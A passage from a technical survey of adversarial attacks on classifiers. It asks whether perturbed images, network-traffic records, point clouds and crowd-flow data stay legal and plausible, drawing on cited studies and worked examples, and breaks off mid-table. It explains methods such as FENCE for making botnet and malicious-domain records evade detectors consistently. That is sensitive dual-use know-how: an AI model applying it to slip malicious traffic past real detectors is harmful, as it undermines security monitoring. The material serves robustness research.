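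Attacks also need larger perturbations on some models than on others. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained four architectures on three image datasets at sizes from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change within which the attack succeeded on 90% of the images. On photographs of vegetable seeds, that threshold corresponds to a typical change of 1.1 to 1.8 grey levels per value for an ordinary ResNet50, depending on resolution. For a classifier built on CLIP, a pretrained vision transformer, it was 0.1 to 0.3.

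That gap could affect the legality rate even if the two models' gradients pointed the same way at every pixel. In an 8-bit image, a change of 1.5 grey levels can push a value that is one level from black or white out of the valid range, but a change of 0.3 can't.

Higher-resolution images contain more values that could leave the valid range, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks need less distortion to succeed as resolution rises, which puts fewer of those values at risk.

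Robust training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data, has a similar effect. It usually increases the perturbation an attack needs, so a robust transformer might give fewer legal examples than an ordinary CNN simply because of its training. On the seed photographs, attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet50 needed the largest perturbation at every resolution.

How much these differences matter depends on when the attack stops. FGSM always moves each value by the full budget, so attacks on two models with the same budget change the inputs by the same amount. DeepFool stops when the predicted label changes, so it alters inputs more on models that are harder to fool.

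Grini and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using the same records and preprocessing for all four models. Perturbation size, training and stopping rules could still have affected their comparison.

### A fair comparison

A fair comparison of architectures would start from the same stored pictures and make resizing and normalisation the first operations inside each model. The attack would change the same coordinates, on the same 0 to 1 scale, whichever model it targeted. The comparison should also use only pictures that every model classifies correctly. In the experiment by Shirian and colleagues, ResNet-50 classified 766 of the 1,000 pictures correctly and ViT-B/16 classified 800 correctly, so at least 566 were suitable for comparing the two.

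A comparison of legality rates also requires an attack that can leave the valid range. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about pictures, checked 120,000 attacked images and found all of them in range and within the budget of 8/255. The attack guaranteed this result by enforcing both limits at every step. The check also found that 7,370 of the images (6.1%) were identical to the originals once saved as 8-bit files. In 7,042 of these cases, the attack had changed the image, but saving it rounded the change away. The other 328 were originals that the experimenters kept because the attack had found nothing usable.

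When the pictures and FGSM budget are the same, architecture can affect legality only by changing the direction in which values near a bound move. Suppose 2% of the values in a 224 by 224 colour picture, or about 3,010, lie within one step of a bound. If the attack moves half of them outwards on one model and 40% on another, about 1,505 and 1,204 values leave the range, respectively. Both attacked pictures are illegal, so the legality rate would be 0% for both models, while the share of out-of-range values would be 1.0% and 0.8%. Comparing architectures therefore requires this share and the average overshoot as well as the legality rate.

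An attack with the same budget can succeed more often on one model than on another, so the test should be repeated with success rates matched, as Duhme and colleagues matched accuracy. Matching success rates gives the more robust model a larger budget. In the earlier example with evenly used grey levels, halving FGSM's budget from 8 grey levels to 4 would cut the share of out-of-range values from 3.1% to 1.6%. A difference that appears only when success rates are matched may therefore come from the size of the perturbation, while one that remains at equal budgets more likely comes from the direction of the gradients.

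Each architecture also needs to be trained several times from different random starting points, with the same training data and, as far as possible, the same training method. Suppose attacks on five CNNs of one design pushed between 0.7% and 1.1% of values out of range. A gap of 0.2 percentage points between one CNN and one transformer would then be weak evidence that architecture affects legality, even with 10,000 test images.

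Finally, the experimenter should rerun each attack with the valid range enforced at every step. Suppose an attack that ignores the range succeeds on 95% of pictures for each of two models, but one that enforces it succeeds on 94% for the first model and 80% for the second. Ignoring the range would then exaggerate the first model's vulnerability by one percentage point and the second's by 15, even if every example from the unrestricted attack was illegal on both.

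## What counts as legal when the data are not images?

A pixel may take any grey level regardless of the other pixels, so an image is in range if each pixel is within its own limits. The columns of a table usually constrain one another, so clipping each column to its own range can still leave a record whose values are inconsistent.

| Rule | Example | What breaks it with every value in range |
|---|---|---|
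| Whole numbers | packets sent | 14.6 packets |
| Categories | exactly one protocol column holds 1 | TCP 0.6 and UDP 0.4 |
| Fixed features | round-trip time of a connection | any change by the attacker |
| Links between features | total bytes = packets × mean size | raising the total alone |

A fixed feature is one the attacker can't change, even though other values could be valid. For example, a network connection could have a different round-trip time, but the attacker can't change it. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, found that 33 of 53 studies considered which features can change.

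Attackers can't see some of the dependencies between features. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) points out that in credit scoring, an applicant controls some features while the lender computes others from them before the model runs. An attacker who doesn't know about the computed features can't keep them consistent with the rest, and a monitoring system that spots the contradiction can reject the record.

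### A network record that contradicts itself

*FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) includes the log of a connection that sent 87 packets of 1,292 bytes each, 112,404 bytes in total. Suppose a classifier takes those three numbers as input and an attack raises the packet count to 100.

| Feature | Original | Attacked | Total corrected | Mean size corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 87 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
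| Mean packet size | 1,292 | 1,292 | 1,292 | 1,124.04 |
| Total bytes | 112,404 | 112,404 | 129,200 | 112,404 |
| Packets × mean size | 112,404 | 129,200 | 129,200 | 112,404 |

Each value in the attacked record looks normal on its own, and the mean packet size is below the 1,500-byte cap that Chernikova and Oprea apply. But 100 packets with a mean size of 1,292 bytes add up to 129,200 bytes, which is 16,796 more than the total in the record.

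Correcting the record can undo much of the attack. Suppose the classifier's "malicious" score falls by 0.02 for each extra packet and rises by 0.00001 for each extra byte. Adding 13 packets lowers the score by 0.26, but correcting the total byte count then raises it by 0.168, which cancels about two thirds of the reduction. Correcting the mean size instead does not affect the score, because this classifier ignores mean size. The attacker would do better to choose the correction during the search than to apply a standard one afterwards.

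An equation is also much harder to satisfy by chance than a range. The records that satisfy it form a surface with zero volume within the box of allowed ranges, so an attack that changes the three columns independently will almost never produce one, however small its steps. Allowing for rounding error thickens the surface only slightly.

Chernikova and Oprea found that Carlini and Wagner's attack produced impossible data when they ran it on a classifier of malicious web domains. In one record, a single computer had contacted the domain 15 times. The attack raised the number of connections to 233.56 but the average per computer only to 59.94, although the two must be equal when there is only one computer. Setting both to 233.56 would make them equal, but the number of connections would still not be a whole number.

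### Learning the rules from data

A dataset may come without a complete list of its rules. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, learned the rules from examples with an algorithm by Leslie Valiant. The algorithm starts with every rule the chosen format can express and deletes any that a real record breaks.

Take four records that pair a protocol with a service: TCP with SSH, TCP with DNS, UDP with DNS, and UDP with NTP. Two rules that survive are:

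- the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP;
- the protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS.

Together they rule out SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP, the two pairs missing from the data. The method handles continuous features by first grouping their values into intervals.

The algorithm can wrongly classify a rare record as impossible. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned the rules from training data alone, 1.7% of the genuine test records in NSL-KDD (the network dataset Grini and colleagues also used) broke at least one rule, as did 0.45% of those in a dataset of phishing websites. For the attack experiments, they learned the rules from the full datasets, so every genuine record complied.

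They also chose the most permissive form of the rules, which favours the attacker. Each rule in this form names only one value per feature. In the example above, no rule of this form holds for all four records, so the ban on SSH over UDP would disappear. With more features, a rule can be true in more ways, so it is more likely to hold for every record. The method kept 5,330 rules for NSL-KDD and 1,995 for the phishing data.

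Sheatsley and colleagues made this search manageable by cutting NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11 and the phishing data from 48 to 10. The cut to NSL-KDD lowered the model's accuracy from 77% to 70%. They then ran PGD for up to 35 steps, moving each continuous feature by 0.01 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. Beyond 10 steps, at least 60% of the examples on each dataset broke a rule, and the highest rate was 82%.

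The next stage tried to repair the invalid examples with a logic solver called DPLL, which looked for feature values that satisfied every rule. The solver could change up to 20% of the features, or two in either dataset. On the phishing data, this repair step raised the model's accuracy under attack by up to 34%.

Part of that gain comes from the scoring, which counts an example as correctly classified if the solver fails to repair it. The solver failed on about 40% of the PGD examples on the phishing data. This scoring makes sense if the real system discards invalid records, but it could produce roughly the reported gain by itself. The study also reports that many examples stopped fooling the model after a successful repair, so the scoring doesn't explain the whole gain.

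Attacks that change few features produced valid examples more often. Sheatsley and colleagues designed one that changes only the most influential feature at each step. After 10 steps, at most 10% of its examples were invalid, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of them.

### Attacks that follow the rules from the start

A year earlier, an overlapping team (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*. They used all 41 features of NSL-KDD and built in rules specifying which features the attack can combine with which protocol. For example, a feature counts as compatible with TCP if at least one training record combines the two.

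The attack adapts JSMA to these rules. For example, if it starts from a UDP connection using the TFTP service and calculates that switching to FTP would help most, it also switches the protocol to TCP, because FTP occurs only with TCP. It then sets every feature that TCP connections can't have to zero and considers only TCP features from then on.

For one NSL-KDD model, the team attacked 3,884 records that the model had not already labelled benign. After the attack, the model labelled at least 99% of the records in each class as benign. The attack changed about four of the 123 input columns on average. It often set the service to IRC and raised the count of accessed files, because both are strongly associated with benign traffic in the training data.

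The team then combined the changes the attack made most often into an "adversarial sketch", a fixed set of changes to apply to any record. Some sketches fooled the model on every record tested. Success rates exceeded 95% in the network data, about as high as in the image datasets used for comparison.

They also restricted which features the attacker could change. The attack's success rate began to fall once the attacker was limited to about 12 features, and was still slightly below 50% with five randomly chosen ones. That test used the attack records that the model classified most confidently, so they weren't easy targets.

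### How both findings can hold

The 82% figure measures the output of an attack that does not enforce the rules. Another attack might still find a valid adversarial example for every record. Similarly, with images, SparseFool succeeded within the valid range, while most of L1-DeepFool's images failed after clipping.

The two studies also differed in what the attacker could do. The 2020 attack could change the protocol and everything that depends on it, then continue searching. In the 2021 study, the solver could adjust only two features after PGD had finished, and its failures counted in the model's favour.

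The rules also differed. The 2020 rules cover which features can occur together but not how their amounts relate, so the contradictory record with 100 packets would pass. The 2021 rules were learned across all the remaining features, and that study also kept each feature within the range observed for the record's original class to preserve the attack's behaviour. The success rate above 95% was therefore achieved under fairly lenient rules.

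Strict rules can hinder even an attack that follows them. In preliminary runs for the 2021 study, Sheatsley and colleagues enforced their learned rules at every step and found that the valid records sometimes formed small, separate regions around the starting point. An attack that moves in small steps can't cross the gaps between them. This supports the later study's claim that constraints offer some protection, but how much depends on the rules and on whether the attack can jump between regions.

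### FENCE: changing linked features together

Chernikova and Oprea's method, FENCE, sorts linked features into families and changes each family as a unit. For one record, it works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for every feature the attacker can change, and pick the feature with the largest.
2. If that feature has no links, take a gradient step on it and shrink the perturbation if it exceeds the L2 budget.
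3. If it belongs to a family, take the step on the family's chosen representative, such as the number of packets, and recompute the other members from the rules. If the result exceeds the budget, halve the step and try again.
4. Repeat until the label changes, then translate the new feature values into actions, such as connections to add.

FENCE recomputes features that depend on each other, which preserves relationships that a range check can't detect. Suppose three connections on one port sent 200, 500 and 800 bytes, and the model receives the total (1,500), the minimum (200) and the maximum (800). An ordinary attack might raise only the total to 3,500, which three connections of at most 800 bytes each can't reach. FENCE can instead add two connections of 1,000 bytes each. The total then becomes 3,500, the minimum stays at 200, the maximum rises to 1,000 and the number of connections rises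 to five.

FENCE only adds traffic, so the malicious connections still work. Chernikova and Oprea tested it on a botnet detector with 756 features, 432 of which the attacker could change. Of the malicious examples that the detector had caught, 99% evaded it at an L2 budget of 16. At budgets above 10, no successful attack needed more than 12 new connections.

The second test used the web-domain classifier and 412 malicious domains that it had classified correctly. The classifier uses 89 features, 31 of them changeable. The table gives success at an L2 budget of 20.

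| Attack | Success | Obeys the links? |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 98% | no |
| Carlini and Wagner, repaired afterwards | 2 of 412 (0.5%) | yes |
| FENCE | 98.3% | yes |
| FENCE with randomly chosen features | 91.7% | yes |

Repairing the finished examples made almost all of them ineffective, while following the links during the search caused no measurable loss. Even choosing features at random worked well, so most of FENCE's advantage over late repair seems to come from staying consistent throughout the search rather than from picking the best feature. A version of FENCE that balances perturbation size against effect reached only 79%.

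Valid feature values can still be hard for an attacker to produce. In one published example, FENCE keeps the ratio of received to sent bytes consistent but raises the domain's registration age from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, the attacker would have to wait almost nine years or obtain an older domain. Chernikova and Oprea note the cost of changing this feature and suggest treating it as fixed where that cost is too high.

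### Constrained Adversarial Perturbation: rules as penalties

FENCE needs a hand-written update for each type of family. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, instead accept any list of rules of the form gⱼ(x) ≤ bⱼ, provided that each gⱼ is differentiable. Two such rules can express an equation. The attack looks for the smallest L2 perturbation δ that changes the label and satisfies every rule, by minimising

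½‖δ‖² + Σⱼ (λⱼζⱼ + ½ρⱼζⱼ²) + the same two terms for the label,

where ζⱼ = max(gⱼ(x + δ) − bⱼ, −λⱼ/ρⱼ).

When the record breaks rule j, ζⱼ is the size of the violation. When the record satisfies the rule by a wide enough margin, ζⱼ is constant and doesn't affect the search. The weights λⱼ and ρⱼ control how strongly the attack penalizes violations of rule j. Each round takes a gradient step on δ and then adds ρⱼζⱼ to λⱼ. At set intervals, the attack multiplies ρⱼ by a constant, up to a limit, for each rule that is still broken. After the last round, it returns the best perturbation it found.

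The growing λⱼ addresses a weakness of the overshoot penalty described earlier, which could leave a pixel just outside its range. Suppose a record breaks a rule by 0.2 and ρⱼ is 1. The squared term alone pulls it back with a force of 0.2, no matter how long the search runs. If the violation stays at 0.2 for ten rounds, λⱼ grows from about 0 to 2 and the total force rises to 2.2. A strong opposing force from the label term can still delay compliance but is less likely to prevent it.

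The method has an individual version, which finds a perturbation for one record, and a universal version, which finds one perturbation for a whole class. The table compares the individual version with PGD and MoEvA2. MoEvA2 is an evolutionary attack that keeps a population of altered records and selects those that best combine a wrong label, a small change and few rule violations. An attack counts as successful only if the altered record satisfies the rules. All the attacks used an L2 budget of 0.4, and the three individual attacks ran for up to 300 rounds.

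| Data | PGD | MoEvA2 | New method, individual | New method, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications (LCLD) | 0.0% | 19.4% | 45.2% | 2.9% |
| Network traffic (IDS) | 2.2% | 63.4% | 83.8% | 58.3% |
| Medical devices (IoMT) | 12.6% | 95.2% | 97.8% | 75.4% |
| Water treatment (SWaT) | 32.8% | 89.0% | 91.2% | 49.6% |
| Water distribution (WADI) | 1.0% | 3.8% | 25.6% | 12.2% |

PGD's failure on the loan data is little evidence that the model is robust, because the individual attack found valid inputs that the model misclassified for almost half of the records of the same kind. The ranking of the stronger attacks depends on computing time. With 625 rounds and a population ten times as large, MoEvA2 reached 69.4% on the loan data, against 56.6% for the new method, and led narrowly on network traffic. Each of its rounds on the loan data took about six times as long.

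The universal attacks started from normal records, so they tested how easily an attacker could make normal activity look abnormal, not how easily an intrusion could pass as normal.

The rules for the two water systems were also weak. Nishad and colleagues had no list of physical laws for them, so they looked for a combination of sensor readings, x · c, that stays near zero in normal operation. An altered record passed if x · c was no more than one standard deviation above its normal mean. Each system had only this one rule, for 51 features in one and 123 in the other, and it set no lower limit. If x · c followed a bell curve, about 16% of genuine normal records would fail. A success rate of 91.2% under this rule doesn't mean the altered readings obey the physics of a water plant.

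The method also doesn't naturally handle rules that require whole numbers or categories, because its search follows a slope and a step from 14 packets to 15 has none. The result has to be checked against these rules separately.

### Benchmarks for tabular models

Simonetto and colleagues built TabularBench to compare defences under the same rules. It covers five datasets and more than 200 trained models. Its attack, CAA, first runs a fast gradient attack adapted to the constraints, then a slower evolutionary search (*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, 2025).

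The table shows accuracy before and after the attack for ordinary training on three of the datasets.

| Model | Botnet traffic (360 rules) | Loans (9 rules) | Phishing links (14 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 → 95.3 | 69.5 → 7.9 | 93.6 → 8.9 |
| RLN | 97.8 → 94.1 | 68.3 → 0.0 | 94.4 → 10.8 |
| VIME | 95.1 → 40.8 | 67.0 → 2.4 | 92.5 → 49.5 |
| STG | 95.3 → 95.3 | 66.4 → 53.6 | 93.3 → 58.0 |
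| TabNet | 96.0 → 0.0 | 67.4 → 0.4 | 93.4 → 11.0 |

The rules are the same for every model in a column, yet accuracy under attack on the botnet data ranges from 0% to 95.3%, so having 360 rules evidently doesn't protect a model by itself. Unchanged accuracy under attack also doesn't prove that no valid adversarial example exists. FENCE evaded a different neural network on this botnet dataset almost every time, although it used another attack and its budget may not be comparable.

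Adversarial training helped in many cases. It raised TabTransformer's accuracy under attack on the loan data from 7.9% to 70.3%, and STG's on phishing links from 58% to 90%.

For models with ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignore the rules and robustness to attacks that follow them. They also conclude that evaluations that ignore the rules overestimate robustness. An attack without rules has more options, so a perfect search would find at least as many errors. The overestimate can still arise if the evaluation discards invalid examples, as in the PGD results above, or if the unconstrained search is weaker.

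*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) ran the same attacks with and without a step that enforces the data's constraints, and found that the step added little to the total time.

Generating records with a model that imitates the data is a less reliable way to satisfy the constraints. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* cites a finding that up to 99% of the records from such models can violate them. A model can reproduce how values are usually distributed and still generate records whose values don't add up to the exact total they should.

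### Point clouds

A point cloud describes an object's shape as a list of points, each with three coordinates. Before classification, software commonly centres the cloud and scales it so that the farthest point lies at distance 1. The valid range is then a ball of radius 1, so a point can be out of range even if each of its coordinates is between −1 and 1. For example, (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) lies about 1.56 from the centre.

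The scaling also means that moving one point can move all the others. Suppose an attack moves one point out to distance 1.25. If the software scales the cloud again, every other point moves 20% closer to the centre. If it doesn't, the model receives a cloud that its own preprocessing could never produce. As with images, it is safest to attack the original coordinates and treat the scaling as part of the model.

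A point inside the ball can still be off the object's surface. A scanner records points where its beam hits something, so apart from measurement noise, a point floating in front of a chair doesn't belong to the chair. Someone could build an object with a bump there, but it would have a different shape.

Projection can return a perturbed point to the surface. On a sphere of radius 1, adding the perturbation (0.1, 0.1, 0) to the point (1, 0, 0) gives (1.1, 0.1, 0), which is about 0.105 outside the sphere. Dividing this vector by its length gives (0.996, 0.091, 0), which keeps most of the sideways movement and removes the outward part.

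Real objects rarely have such a simple formula. If a triangle mesh of the surface is available, the attack can move each point to the nearest spot on any triangle. Otherwise, it can fit a plane to the neighbouring original points and remove the part of the perturbation perpendicular to that plane. In the sphere example, the plane gives (1, 0.1, 0), which is still 0.005 outside the sphere. This error grows with the size of the step and is worst at sharp edges. After either correction, the attacker must run the model again, as after clipping.

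### Crowd-flow forecasts

A crowd-flow model divides a city into cells and predicts how many people will enter and leave each one. Its input is a series of recent counts. In a closed area where every trip ends within the interval, each person who leaves one cell enters another, so total inflow must equal total outflow.

Suppose three cells have outflows of 10, 6 and 4 and inflows of 7, 8 and 5, so both totals are 20. An attack that raises the first inflow from 7 to 10 leaves every count in an ordinary range, but total inflow becomes 23 while total outflow stays at 20. A legal perturbation has to add the same number of people to both totals.

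The nearest correction spreads the difference of 3 over all six counts, lowering each inflow by 0.5 and raising each outflow by 0.5. Both totals become 21.5. This satisfies the equation but not the whole-number rule. Adding three people to one of the outflows satisfies both but is a larger change. The corrected data may still describe an impossible journey if the two cells are too far apart to travel between in one interval.

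In real cities, some trips cross the city limits and some last longer than one interval, so a detector has to allow some difference between the totals. An attacker can use that allowance.

Successive inputs must also agree where they overlap. If a model takes counts from the last eight half-hours and makes a new forecast every half-hour, seven of the eight counts for each cell appear again in the next input. An attack that computes a fresh perturbation for each forecast will usually give two different counts for the same half-hour, and a detector can find the mismatch by comparing each input with the previous one. To avoid this, the attacker has to choose each false count when it first appears, before knowing the later counts, and keep it for the next seven forecasts.

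## Is an example that stays in range also plausible?

Legality only requires every pixel value to stay in range, so random static of any size is legal, while a holiday photograph with one pixel slightly brighter than white is not. There are about 10^7,398 legal 8-bit colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and nearly all of them look like static.

### Legal noise with a confident label

Classifiers don't reject such pictures either. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted it to raise the probability a network assigned to a chosen class. After each step they projected the picture back into the valid range, and they stopped once the probability passed 0.9. With an ordinary CIFAR10 network, the finished pictures still looked like noise, but the network confidently labelled them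 as classes such as cat or truck. They aren't adversarial examples in the strict sense, because they weren't made by altering a correctly classified original.

To compare these pictures with photographs, Salvatore and colleagues estimated how many independent directions each set varies in. They computed the variances v₁, v₂, … along the set's principal directions and took (Σvᵢ)²/Σvᵢ², which equals k when k directions share the variance equally and the rest have none. The result was about 10 for real CIFAR10 photographs of one class and about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for the noise pictures. The search for noise pictures inflates the second figure somewhat, because it starts from noise spread over the whole box and stops at the first success. Even so, the network confidently labelled noise that varied in almost every direction.

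The same happened with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Photographs that fit a vague description such as "an image of a cat" typically score about 0.3. Salvatore and colleagues set a target of 0.6 and reached it with pictures that looked like noise, even when the text was random letters.

Networks trained to resist attacks did better. For the most robust ones, the estimate fell to about 250 directions, and for a few classes, such as horse, dog and deer, the search produced recognisable animals.

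### Statistical and physical plausibility

An input is statistically plausible if the data source would produce it with reasonable probability. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* makes this precise for tables. An altered record x′ with true label y is consistent if

P(X = x′ | y) > τ,

where τ is a threshold that the experimenter chooses. (The paper writes ε for the threshold, which has nothing to do with the attack's budget.) A record that gives someone 1.5 children fails because that value never occurs. A record with a birth year of 1980 and a death year of 1950 fails because the two values never occur together, though each is common.

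The probability depends on the label, so a record can be consistent for one class and anomalous for another. It can also be consistent for its own class and still fit another class better. Suppose a loan application has probability 0.001 among people who repay and 0.01 among people who default, and the two groups are equally large. With a threshold of τ = 0.0005, the application is consistent with "repays", but ten out of eleven such applicants default, so a model that predicts default is probably correct.

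The paper's attack doesn't fully enforce this definition. It maps records into a space that reflects how features relate, which encourages consistent results, but its final projection checks only that each value is possible on its own. A record with a death date earlier than the birth date could therefore pass. The attack's success rates of 94% to 99.8% on three datasets count records that stay in range and leave fixed features unchanged, but some of those records may be inconsistent.

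A probability threshold is hard to set for images. Suppose camera noise makes each of 3,072 values equally likely to land on any of three grey levels. Each exact photograph of a scene then has a probability of about 10^−1,466, and the probability is far smaller for a larger photograph. The most probable picture can also be unusual. If instead each value lands most often on its true level, the most probable picture has no noise, which a real camera would almost never produce.

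An input is physically plausible if some scene and some sensor could produce it. A lens spreads each point of light over neighbouring pixels, and most colour cameras measure one colour per pixel and fill in the other two from nearby pixels. A full-size camera image is therefore unlikely to contain the separate, unrelated changes in every colour value that a gradient attack usually adds. Shrinking the photograph before classification weakens this constraint.

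An image can be plausible in one sense but not the other. A cow painted purple is easy to photograph but improbable in any ordinary dataset. One of the datasets that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used consists entirely of pictures from image generators, so a typical picture is statistically plausible within that dataset even though no camera took it.

### An attack that can only draw genuine pictures

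Testing whether attacks leave the data requires knowing which inputs belong to it. For photographs nobody has a reliable test, partly because different lenses and compression methods leave different traces. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, therefore drew their own dataset, in which the task is to say whether a curve crosses itself. They made each picture as follows:

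1. Draw 1,200 random numbers, which define a curve.
2. Compute 100 points along the curve.
3. Connect the points and check by geometry whether the line crosses itself. This gives the correct label.
4. Shade each pixel according to its distance from the nearest point, giving a greyscale picture of 60 by 60 pixels.

The pictures this process can produce form the data manifold, a curved surface inside the space of all possible inputs. A picture depends only on the two coordinates of each of the 100 points, so the surface has at most 200 dimensions, while the box has 3,600. The surface therefore has zero volume in the box, and an attack on the pixels will almost certainly move a picture off it.

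Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million such pictures and ran two attacks on it, both using projected gradient descent with an L2 budget. One changed the pixels, while the other changed the 1,200 numbers, redrew the picture and recomputed the label, so its output was always a genuine, correctly labelled picture.

| Attack | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.75% |
| On the pixels | 0.15 | 12.86% |
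| On the curve's numbers | 0.075 | 94.8% |

The two budgets aren't comparable, because one measures changes to pixels and the other measures changes to the numbers behind the curve. But a larger budget would not have helped the second attack. Kindermans and Staats tried nine budgets up to 4.8, and 0.075 was the most effective. Larger changes altered the curve visibly, and the new curve was often easier to classify. A better search might still find errors that this attack missed.

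The pixel attack changed the picture very little. If black and white differ by 1, an L2 change of 0.15 over 3,600 pixels is typically 0.64 grey levels per pixel. The 12.86% includes every error within the budget, so some of those pictures may also have been out of range, and clipping them wouldn't return them to the manifold.

The two attacks also caused different kinds of error. About 6% of ordinary test pictures lay so close to the true boundary between the classes that a minimal change to the curve would create or remove a crossing, but these borderline pictures accounted for 53% of the network's ordinary mistakes. The attack on the curve's numbers also tended to cause errors on borderline pictures, which look ambiguous to people. The pixel attack caused errors on easy and hard pictures alike.

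### Is leaving the data the cause of the errors?

Kindermans and Staats tested this by adding random noise, with a typical L2 length of 4.8, to the training pictures, so that pictures within 0.15 of a clean one were no longer unusual. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors again clustered near the true boundary.

This fits the manifold explanation but doesn't prove it. Noise training also makes a network's output change less between nearby points, which would weaken attacks whether or not the manifold mattered. The noise-trained network was still more vulnerable to the attack than to random noise of the same length, although the two are equally probable under the widened data. When Kindermans and Staats split the attack on this network into a part along the original surface and a part leading off it, the part leading off the surface caused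 most of the effect.

The result probably overstates how well a network would resist this kind of attack on real photographs. The training set was about 55 times the size of ImageNet, with perfect labels. When trained on only about 33,000 pictures, the same set-up reached 89.35% accuracy on unaltered test pictures. When a network makes that many mistakes on unaltered pictures, an attacker can find more plausible pictures that it misclassifies. Kindermans and Staats also acknowledge two earlier studies that found adversarial errors on the manifold, and they expect noise training to become harder as images get larger. At 120 by 120 pixels, with the budget doubled to keep the change per pixel the same, accuracy with noise training fell to 88.52%.

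### How little of the box a class fills

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the space that real image classes occupy. For each class, they found the principal directions of its pictures, recorded the lowest and highest value along each direction, and multiplied the lengths of these intervals. This gives the volume of a rotated box around the class, in units where the full box of legal images has volume 1. They report

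λ = −ln(volume)/n,

where n is the number of values in a picture. The typical side of the class's box is then e^−λ. The table converts their class averages into side lengths.

| Dataset | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Food | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| AI-generated pictures | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

A 32 by 32 colour picture has 3,072 dimensions, so a side of 0.45 means that the average seed class fills about 10^−1,067 of the legal box. At 96 by 96 pixels, the fraction is about 10^−35,000. Much of the trend occurs because neighbouring pixels are nearly identical at higher resolution, so the class barely varies in the directions that would make them differ.

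The measurement exaggerates the trend. A set with fewer pictures than values per picture is flat in some directions, so its volume is zero. The seed dataset has 300 pictures per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made 100 flipped, rotated, cropped, filtered or compressed variants of each. The resulting 30,000 pictures outnumber the values per picture about ten to one at 32 by 32, but only just exceed the 27,648 values at 96 by 96, so the smallest intervals there are measured as too short. For independent, bell-shaped data, this effect would account for about 0.4 of the rise in λ from 0.80 to 2.91. Variants of one photograph are far from independent, so the true effect could be larger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the variants as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class.

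Even the rough figures rule out the theorem by Shafahi and colleagues as an explanation of actual adversarial examples. The theorem guarantees a legal adversarial example near most images of a class only if the class is spread widely over the box. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues put their volumes into a corrected version of the formula, with πε² in the exponent where the published statement has 2πε². For the average seed class at 32 by 32 pixels, the guarantee then applies only when the typical change per value reaches about half the distance from black to white, whereas actual attacks succeed with changes of around one grey level.

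Because the class regions have such small volumes, being within the valid range is almost no evidence that an image lies in its class's region. The small volumes don't by themselves prove that a given attacked image has left its class, since an attacked photograph starts inside that region and moves only slightly.

### When the change alters the correct label

An attack can also fail in the opposite way, by turning the picture into a plausible example of another class. If an altered horse now looks like a deer, a model that answers "deer" is arguably right. Kindermans and Staats could recompute the label for their curves, but a person has to check whether a photograph's class has changed.

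*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* checked this for CIFAR10 at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. Its best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images after AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified those images and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The study counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

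By that rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of them, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The others showed no clear object. The study's headline figure of "about 10%" is instead the average human error rate, calculated on the assumption that people would have correctly labelled all 7,371 attacked images that the model got right.

The attack caused only some of those human errors. People averaged about 64% on the 2,629 attacked images, which the study reports as 25% below their accuracy on the unaltered versions. If that means percentage points, they misread about 11% of the originals as well, and the attack would account for about 660 of the roughly 950 human errors. The raters were a few members of the team, and they saw the attacked version of every picture before the original.

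These figures shouldn't be applied to ordinary models, because this network was the most robust of its kind at the time. The study cites earlier evidence that people are more easily fooled by attacks on networks trained for robustness. An attack on an ordinary network can stop at a much smaller change, which is less likely to turn one animal into another. Checking the labels of attacked images therefore matters more as models become more robust. For this network, dropping the 727 images raises accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%.

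### Can people tell that a picture has been altered?

Some attacks place no limit on the size of the change and rely on the result looking natural. For example, they may recolour a wall or redraw the picture with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for testing whether the results look natural and applies it to six attacks.

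Participants recruited online first pass a colour-vision test and a comprehension test. Each then rates 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 attacked ones, mostly of different scenes, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six more pictures serve as attention checks.

Fazlija and colleagues use an equivalence test, in which an attack passes only if the data show that the average ratings of real and attacked pictures lie within 0.2 points of each other. They chose this margin from the variation in the ratings of real photographs. An ordinary significance test would suit this question badly because it looks for a difference in ratings, and a study with few participants may find none simply because it is small.

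The 346 participants who completed the study gave these ratings. The target model was a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks.

| Attack | Method | Attack success rate | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
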